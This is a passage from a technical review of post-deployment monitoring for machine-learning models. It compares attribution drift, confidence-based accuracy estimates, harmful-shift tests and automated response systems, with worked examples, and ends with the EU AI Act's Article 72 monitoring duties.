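The first two rows support the paper's main argument, that feature rankings can stay the same while performance falls. But in the crime data, the rankings changed greatly and performance also fell. AUROC fell by at least one percentage point in 13 of the 22 conditions. An alarm for any change in the order of the top five attributions would have gone off in nine of those 13, and in four of the nine conditions with smaller losses. This is a weak relationship. Some of the published agreement figures also can't be right,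 such as 33% agreement between two lists of five positions.

Zafar and colleagues suggest that the rankings stayed stable because Shapley values explain one case at a time. A simpler explanation is that noise can change every feature's attribution by the same proportion. Suppose a score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Adding equally large independent noise to all three raises every mean absolute attribution by 41%, so the ranking stays the same, but the correlation between the distorted and original scores is only 0.71.

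The most worrying result comes from adding strong noise to age and race in the COMPAS data. The table shows the share of non-reoffenders that the random forest wrongly predicted would reoffend.

| Group | False-positive rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |

The gap between the groups' false-positive rates grew by 6.6 points, and age was not among the top five attributions before or after. The paper concludes that an auditor who relied on stable attributions would miss the harm.

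An auditor who looked only at the top five features might well miss the change. But the efficiency property means that the attributions can't all have stayed the same when the predictions changed this much. The model predicted reoffending far more often in both groups. Accuracy fell by only about four points because the model also correctly identified more of the people who did reoffend. Counting its predictions by group would have revealed the change without any labels.

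### A remedy that always raises the alarm

The FMMO study uses a surrogate, a small decision tree trained to imitate the larger model's predictions. Zafar and colleagues fit one tree to the original test data and another to the distorted data, then compare which features matter most in each. They found the surrogate much more sensitive than Shapley values.

The small decision tree's feature ranking was too sensitive to be a useful indicator of lost accuracy. The order of its top five features changed in all 22 conditions, including the credit example in which AUROC stayed at 75.7%. Small decision trees can change considerably when their training data changes slightly, so refitting one on another sample of undistorted data might also produce a different order. The study did not include this control.

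The full framework raises an alarm if any of its signals does. Besides the two feature rankings, it includes a classifier that looks for changes in the inputs and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. It raised an alarm in every condition, but a monitor that always raised an alarm would have achieved the same result. The researchers acknowledge that further tests are needed to assess the risk of false alarms.

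### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The framework's fourth signal, confidence-based performance estimation, estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities instead of labels. It relies on calibration, meaning that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Suppose a lender's model gives five borrowers repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and predicts repayment whenever the probability is above 0.5. Its chances of being right are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, so its estimated accuracy is their average, 76%. If later borrowers are harder to judge and all get probabilities near 0.6, the estimate falls to about 60%.

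In Zafar and colleagues' random forest results, this estimate was more informative than the surrogate. It stayed within its normal range on the spending data, where distortion barely affected AUROC, and triggered an alarm on the crime data, where AUROC fell by nine points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that applies the idea to several kinds of confidence score, mainly for medical images taken under varying conditions.

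The estimate fails when the probabilities are no longer calibrated. If a recession makes all borrowers less likely to repay but their files look the same, the estimate stays at 76%. In the XOR example, a model that is fully confident in its outputs gets an estimated accuracy of 100% even though its real accuracy is zero. Calibration also got worse in the Australian hospital model, where the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed admission rates grew from 1.2 percentage points in the training period to an average of 4.7 in later years.

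### Estimating the damage from each feature

Decker and colleagues aim to estimate how much performance a shift has cost and which features are responsible. Their method, explanatory performance estimation (XPE), has four steps:

1. Match new cases to labelled baseline cases so that the total distance between matched cases is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance.
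2. Assume that each new case has the same correct answer as its match.
3. Calculate the model's loss when only some features have their new values and the others have the values from the match.
4. Use Shapley values to divide the change in loss among the features.

Suppose the loss for one applicant is 0.2 with the matched values, 0.8 if only income takes its new value, 0.2 if only debt does, and 0.9 if both do. Income adds 0.6 when it changes first and 0.7 when it changes second, so its share is 0.65. Debt adds nothing when it changes first and 0.1 when it changes second, so its share is 0.05. The shares sum to the total increase of 0.70. Most of that increase comes from income, so the engineer should look at income first.

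The second step is the main source of risk. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the correct answers differ by at most ε between cases before and after the shift, the estimated loss is wrong by at most 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is reasonable to assume that ε is small when a camera lens gets dirty, because the dirt doesn't change what is in front of the camera. The assumption is less reasonable when customers have changed their behaviour, and nobody can check it without labels.

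XPE was compared with the change in ordinary attributions between a new case and its match, using images with simulated faults such as fog and speckles. The correlation with the real change in loss ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for XPE's scores. For the change in attributions, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.32 and was mostly below 0.1.

Results were much worse for tabular data. The researchers replaced a quarter of the values in one column with the column's average, in four datasets with two models each. XPE's correlation with the change in loss was at most 0.12 in seven of the eight tests, and 0.43 in the other. The correlation between changes in attributions and the change in loss ranged from −0.13 to 0.10. These correlations are across individual cases, whose losses are harder to estimate than the average loss of a batch. Even so, they give little reason to think that the features whose attributions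 shift most are the ones increasing the loss.

Even a direct estimate of performance depends on knowing what caused a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing two estimation methods on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled baseline cases that resemble current ones. It assumes that people with the same recorded features are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport copies labels between matched cases, as XPE does.

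The simulations covered a real fall in listening, a database fault that recorded zero activity for half the users, and both together. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, and the error from assuming that performance had not changed.

| Cause | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
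| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than either method. The engineer can't use attributions to choose between the methods, because attributions depend on the recorded activity, where a zero can mean either that the user stopped listening or that the database lost the data. Leest and colleagues therefore propose also recording faults in the data pipeline, such as failed database joins, and reproducing them on labelled data to measure their effect.

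### Do attributions shift first?

None of these studies measures the time between a shift in attributions and a later loss of performance. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) measures it for models that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as bitcoin transactions joined by payments. The attributions score the links.

One study counted a model as failing when its prediction sets missed the correct answer more than 10% of the time. A prediction set is a group of possible answers that the model gives in place of a single answer. This kind of failure tends to happen before the model's accuracy drops.

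Szandala and Raczkowski expected attributions to shift before accuracy falls only if the model has another pattern it can use. Suppose it can recognise a type of graph from either of two patterns, A and B, and A gradually disappears. The attributions move from A to B while the answers are still correct, and the model fails only once B disappears too. If both disappear at once, the model fails without an earlier shift in attributions to serve as a warning.

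They tested seven kinds of change on artificial graphs, with 30 runs each. Their main monitor tracks how much attribution the originally important link types have lost. Each step is a batch of 64 graphs. A positive lead means the alarm came before the failure.

| Change | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|
| Links in pattern A thin out | +9 |
| Points in pattern A disappear | +13 |
| Points disappear while irrelevant links appear | +8 |
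| Links in pattern A reroute through new points | −14 |
| Both patterns collapse suddenly | −1 |
| Irrelevant links appear (harmless) | No alarms |
| Background links multiply (harmful) | No alarms |

In the last case, the model failed in all 30 runs and the monitor never raised an alarm. The monitor also reacted too late to rerouted links, because the new links were of the same type as the old ones and made up for the loss. A second monitor, which tracks how attribution is spread across types of link, detected the extra background links in 29 of 30 runs. Combining the two monitors gave a lead of 8.5 steps for rerouted links instead of a delay. The researchers added this combination after seeing the first results, so it needs a new test.

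The amount of warning depended on the model. The researchers deleted pattern A from the original graphs and measured how accurate each of 30 models remained. For the 18 models that stayed above 96% accuracy, the warning came a median of 29 steps before accuracy fell when points disappeared. For the other 12, it came a median of 3.5 steps after accuracy fell, across the gradual changes. An engineer could run the deletion test before release, but only with labels and a good guess about which pattern will disappear.

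Szandala and Raczkowski found that attributions did not give earlier warnings than simpler monitors of the graphs. They set each monitor's threshold to avoid false alarms in the harmless case. Across all the harmful changes they compared, the median lead was then 8 steps for a monitor of the number of links per point and 3 steps for attributions.

In a test with real bitcoin data, the researchers first removed well-connected transactions and later disguised illicit transactions as legitimate ones. Monitoring attributions gave a median of 27 steps' warning, with no false alarms in 15 stable runs. Monitoring links gave 32 steps' warning but produced two false alarms. These lead times are partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers scheduled the more harmful change second. When a real darknet market shut down, the new illicit transactions looked different and the model missed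 them, but the attribution monitors raised no alarm in 15 runs. The researchers have not yet tested their method on gradual, naturally occurring harm.

### Which changes can attributions reveal?

For a fixed model, an attribution monitor's response to a change depends on whether the change affects features the model uses. The effect on accuracy also depends on the correct answers. The table shows what each type of monitor would typically detect, given enough data.

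| Change | Accuracy | Inputs | Attributions | Estimated accuracy from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An important feature goes missing | Falls | Shift | Shift | Usually falls |
| An ignored feature starts to matter, as in XOR | Falls | Shift | No shift | Unchanged |
| Correct answers change but inputs don't | Falls | No shift | No shift | Unchanged |
| An ignored feature changes harmlessly | Unchanged | Shift | No shift | Unchanged |
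| An important feature moves to values the model handles well | Unchanged | Shift | Shift | Usually similar |

Attributions are most useful in the first and fourth rows, where they help an engineer tell whether a broken input matters. Ignoring every input alarm for a feature with little importance can hide a failure. In the XOR example, it would silence the alarm for x₂, the only one that could have revealed the failure before the labels arrived.

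## When should an alarm lead to action?

An alarm is worth acting on if it is probably right and leaves time to prevent some of the harm. Engineers use four figures to judge this. The detection rate is the share of harmful changes that set off the monitor. The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor goes off in a week or month without a harmful change, and it has to cover every test run in that period because repeated tests produce more false alarms. Lead time is the time between the alarm and a measurable loss of performance. The fourth figure is the share of alarms that precede real harm, which depends on the first two figures and on how common harm is.

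### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 2% of weeks are harmful, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of harmful weeks and 5% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 weeks, it would raise 18 alarms in the 20 harmful weeks and 49 in the 980 harmless weeks. Of the 67 alarms, 18 would be real, or about 27%.

Catching all 20 harmful weeks would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. When harm is rare, most alarms come from the many harmless weeks, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful weeks. In a benchmark where half of the weeks were harmful, the same monitor would look much better because 95% of its alarms would be real.

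Before counting real alarms, the engineer has to define them, for example as alarms followed within four weeks by a fall in accuracy of more than five points. With a longer window, more alarms will look right by chance. Average lead time is misleading if it leaves out missed failures. A monitor that catches only one failure in ten, but a month ahead, would have an average lead time of a month. The median over all failures, counting each miss as zero lead time, is less misleading.

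The lead time needed depends on the response. A bank that takes months to validate a new model can't use ten days' notice to retrain, but it can start sending applications to its underwriters.

### Testing a monitor before relying on it

The natural first test is to replay past data in order, giving the monitor only the data available at the time. But with one harmful week in 50, three years of records contain only about three failures, too few to estimate a detection rate. The engineer can create more failures by injecting faults into normal data.

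Leest and colleagues provide a useful list of faults to inject, based on how data pipelines break:

- One field goes missing.
- A failed join between two tables removes a whole group of fields.
- A stored summary stops refreshing, so the model receives old values.
- A live stream of events falls behind.
- A conversion changes, such as the table that turns payment codes into payment types.
- A software update changes how the pipeline calculates several features at once.

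They injected most of these faults at two levels of severity. For example, they made one feature unavailable in half or all of the cases, and froze summaries of users' listening for 7 or 14 days. Varying the severity shows how bad a fault has to get before the monitor reacts. Injected faults tend to be cleaner than real ones, so a monitor that detects them may still miss a messier failure.

The test data should also include harmless changes, such as a holiday season, a marketing campaign or a new model version with the same accuracy. Otherwise, a monitor that reacts to any change will look excellent. It takes a lot of harmless data to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises no alarms in 60 harmless weeks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5% a week. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 harmless weeks without an alarm.

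The engineer should set the thresholds before looking at outcomes. Suppose a useless monitor has a 30% chance of going off by luck before any given failure. It has only about a 5% chance of seeming to predict at least six of ten past failures. But if the engineer tries 50 unrelated variants, there is a 91% chance that at least one will do so. The engineer can avoid this by setting the threshold on older data and testing it once on newer data.

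In the connected-parking system of Weiß and colleagues, a drift alarm went off ten minutes after a software update that had changed the data. This is encouraging, but one event isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the alarm gave no warning before the change.

### Tests that react only to harm

Harmful-shift tests reduce false alarms by ignoring changes that don't affect performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, track the model's risk, meaning its average loss, which can simply be its error rate. From labelled data collected before release, they calculate an upper bound U on the original risk. As labels arrive after release, they update a lower bound L on the average risk so far. With a tolerance ε, the alarm goes off when

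L > U + ε.

The lower bound on the deployed model's error rate is valid at all times simultaneously, so constant checking doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of 1,000 test cases. In one simulation, a sample of this size added about 2.5 points of uncertainty. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound exceeds 17.5%.

One experiment applied the test to a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Several distortions visibly changed the images, but only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful. To a person, that change may look the mildest. A test for any shift would have raised an alarm for all of these distortions.

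The method needs a loss with a known maximum, independent cases, and labels, which may arrive late. The labelled cases must also be representative, and a lender's repayment records are not.

Averaging the error rate over all cases since release can also make the test slow. If the error rate is 10% for 600 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average passes 15% only after another 200 cases. If the jump came after 6,000 cases, it would take another 2,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, much as e-detectors do. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the shift is more harmful.

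If labels are scarce, a second model can supply provisional ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct the error rate estimated from these provisional labels. Suppose the provisional labels give an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled batch. On a small labelled sample, they give 14%, but the true rate is 18%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 14%) = 16%. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, but the estimate is then noisier and the alarm comes later.

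In Zhang and colleagues' main image test, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the version using only true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none in the period tested. The tests raise an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the risk has already crossed the limit, so these alarms confirm harm instead of predicting it. In most of their tests, they also allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed the alarms further.

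Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, present a method that needs labels only before release. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from the inputs. Using labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at least 80% of flagged cases actually have large errors. After release, they track the share of cases flagged.

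Suppose the second model flags 10% of all cases before release, made up of 8% with large errors and 2% with small errors that it flags by mistake. If it later flags 18%, at least 16% of cases should have large errors, twice the 8% it correctly flagged before. This holds only if mistaken flags stay at or below 2% of all cases. A new group of customers whom the second model wrongly flags would break this assumption and could cause a false alarm. Like other label-free monitors, the test also misses concept drift if the inputs don't change.

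The researchers created about 7,300 shifts in four tabular datasets by bringing back groups of cases mostly left out of training. Although this set-up was designed to make models fail, only about 41% of the shifts were harmful according to the same test with true labels. The label-free version detected 83% of those, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The second models predicted the exact size of errors poorly, but they only had to separate large errors from small ones.

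Another approach is to run an ordinary drift test first and then check whether a response is worthwhile. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that process radio signals, which can change between winter and spring as leaves grow on the trees. Its system trains a small network on the original data, then compares old and new data using both the raw signals and the network's internal features. It then uses a utility function to assess whether to retrain. The system reached F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.88 on two tasks, better than ten standard detectors. Because the new data has no labels, the check relies on changes in the signals to show when the model needs retraining, which they don't always do.

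The simplest utility check compares the cost of leaving a shift alone with the cost of retraining. Suppose a shift causes one extra error per 100 decisions, each error costs $50, and the lender will make 10,000 decisions before its next scheduled retraining. The shift will cost $5,000, so an extra retraining that costs $8,000 isn't worthwhile. The hard part is estimating the number of extra errors without labels.

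### Choosing a response

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that recent harmful-shift detectors are not connected to any response procedure. The best response depends partly on its cost, since an uncertain alarm may justify a cheap response even when it doesn't justify an expensive one. For example, if 27% of alarms are real, a $2,000 response pays for itself only if it prevents more than about $7,400 of harm per real alarm.

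The first step after an alarm is to investigate, which can be as simple as checking for missing values and recent software releases. The next is to label a small random sample. Suppose the model's error rate is normally 5% and rises to 20% in a harmful week. After each alarm, a reviewer checks 50 cases, and the lender takes further action only if the model got at least six wrong. The model makes that many errors in about 95% of harmful weeks and 4% of harmless ones. Of the 67 alarms in 1,000 weeks, about 19 pass this check and 17 of those are real, so the check raises the share of real alarms from 27% to about 90%.

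In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses among responses automatically. The table shows the cost they assigned to each response, in arbitrary units, and when that response is most likely to help.

| Response | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label recent cases | The size of the harm is unclear | 0.05 per case |
| Recalibrate the probabilities | The model still ranks cases well | 0.2 |
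| Hand cases to a person or another fallback | Errors may be serious and the cause is unknown | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | Inputs look different but mean the same | 1.0 |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent update to the model caused the problem | 1.5 |
| Retrain | The right answers have changed and reliable new labels exist | 12.0 |

The system uses monitoring signals to estimate the probability of each of four situations: no drift, a change in inputs, concept drift, or a change in one subgroup. It then picks the response with the largest expected net benefit. Suppose that if the inputs have changed, adapting the model is worth 5 units and recalibrating it is worth 2, and that otherwise both are worth nothing. Adapting always uses 1 unit of resources, and recalibrating uses 0.2. If the probability of changed inputs is 70%, adapting gains 0.7 × 5 − 1.0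 = 2.5 and recalibrating gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2, so the system adapts. At 20%, adapting gains nothing and recalibrating gains 0.2, so recalibrating is the better of the two.

A separate safety check can override this choice. The system labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, set at 20% in the experiments, the system hands cases to a fallback and schedules a rollback or retraining. Minimum waiting times prevent it from doing either too often. With an observed error rate of 10%, a standard bound needs about 150 labels to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 20%, and repeated checks need more labels.

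The researchers tested the system on images of lymph-node tissue from a sequence of hospitals. Labels arrived 50 steps late.

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Choose responses, no safety check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Choose responses, with safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

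Detection took 22 steps with alarms alone and 20 with the full system, so nearly all of the improvement came from the response. However, the ranking by total cost depends on the assumed prices, and a company where retraining is cheap might do well by retraining on a schedule. When labels arrive late, the safety check can't yet cover the newest cases, so it may miss a sudden failure at first.

*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a different order for models that control mobile networks. The system acts only after a divergence has lasted for a set period. It first recalibrates, then fine-tunes on recent data, then switches to another model, and falls back to a simple rule-based policy only if no substitute exists. The paper leaves the thresholds and the length of that period to future studies.

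Switching to the safe policy only as a last resort makes sense if a few minutes of poor performance do little harm, as with slower downloads. If a single error could be irreversible, as with an insulin pump or a robot near people, the system should switch to the safe policy first and then look for the cause. The fallback also has to be safe in the new conditions. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm but not for a car in the fast lane.

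### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining assumes that the recent data is a good guide to the future, which is wrong if the data feed is broken. Suppose 10% of a streaming service's users are inactive, and 60% of them will cancel, compared with 10% of active users. A failed join then records zero activity for a random half of all users. The group with zero recorded activity now consists of the 10% who are inactive and another 45% who are active. Its cancellation rate is

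(0.10 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10)/0.55 = 19%.

A model retrained on this data learns that users with zero activity have a 19% risk. After an engineer repairs the join, the model keeps predicting 19% for users who really are inactive, although their true risk is 60%. If the monitor takes its new baseline from the faulty period, the repair will also set off an alarm.

Lamaakal and colleagues' four situations don't include a broken data feed. Their system would probably classify one as a change in inputs and might adapt the model to it. An automatic system should therefore check the data pipeline before it changes any weights.

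Retraining can still be reasonable if a fault will last, as when Google's engineers retrained a recommendation model that had lost a feature. To compare the options, Leest and colleagues reproduce the current population and all known faults on old labelled data, measure the model's performance, then remove one fault and measure again. If the F1 score rises from 0.60 to 0.68, repairing that fault improves the score by 0.08. This helps engineers decide what to repair first, because a large fault may hardly affect the model's performance, while a short delay in one important feature may greatly reduce it.

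Retraining on a mix of old and new data limits the damage if the change turns out to be temporary. After the software update, Weiß and colleagues retrained their system with 60% new and 40% old examples. Its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.65 on the new data and stayed at 0.69 on the old data. They used true labels in place of an operator's feedback, so a real operator's mistakes might reduce the gain.

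### Should several monitors have to agree?

An engineer with three monitors can act when any of them goes off, when two do, or only when all three do. Suppose each has the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, 90% and 5%, and harm still occurs in 2% of weeks. If the monitors err independently, the results are:

| Rule | Harm detected | False alarms per harmless week | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
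| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% | 12% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 0.7% | 73% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 99% |

If the monitors err independently, requiring two to agree looks best here, since it detects more harm than a single monitor and gives far fewer false alarms. But monitors of the same model seldom err independently. For example, a holiday can change the inputs, actions and attributions all at once. Suppose such events set off all three monitors in 2.5% of harmless weeks, which accounts for half of each monitor's false alarms. Then only 42% of alarms are real when two monitors must agree, and 37% when all three must. Adding another monitor would help only if it had a different source of error from the holidays that affect these three, as a small labelled sample would.

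Requiring all monitors to agree also delays action until the slowest one raises an alarm. Weiß and colleagues accept this delay to avoid needless retraining. They may have good reason to, because even before the update, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for one service's processor load was 0.1475, just below the limit of 0.15.

The evidence needed before acting can depend on the response. One alarm can be enough to start an investigation or label a sample, since these take little effort, while retraining can require agreement between several monitors and confirmation from labels. If errors could be irreversible, one alarm should also be enough to switch to a safe policy.

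### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems after release. These include models used to assess people's creditworthiness. According to Standard Intelligence's *Post Market Monitoring*, the provider must collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the analysis must also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The system's technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

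These duties do not fully apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The original law, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The amended *Article 72* sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance that includes a template, only three months before the deadline for stand-alone systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

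The article does not specify which signals to monitor, how large a shift is acceptable, or how quickly a provider must respond to an alarm. It also does not guarantee that the provider will have labels. A company that sells a lending model may have to get repayment records from the bank that uses the model, so the two need to agree in advance on what data the bank will share and how soon.
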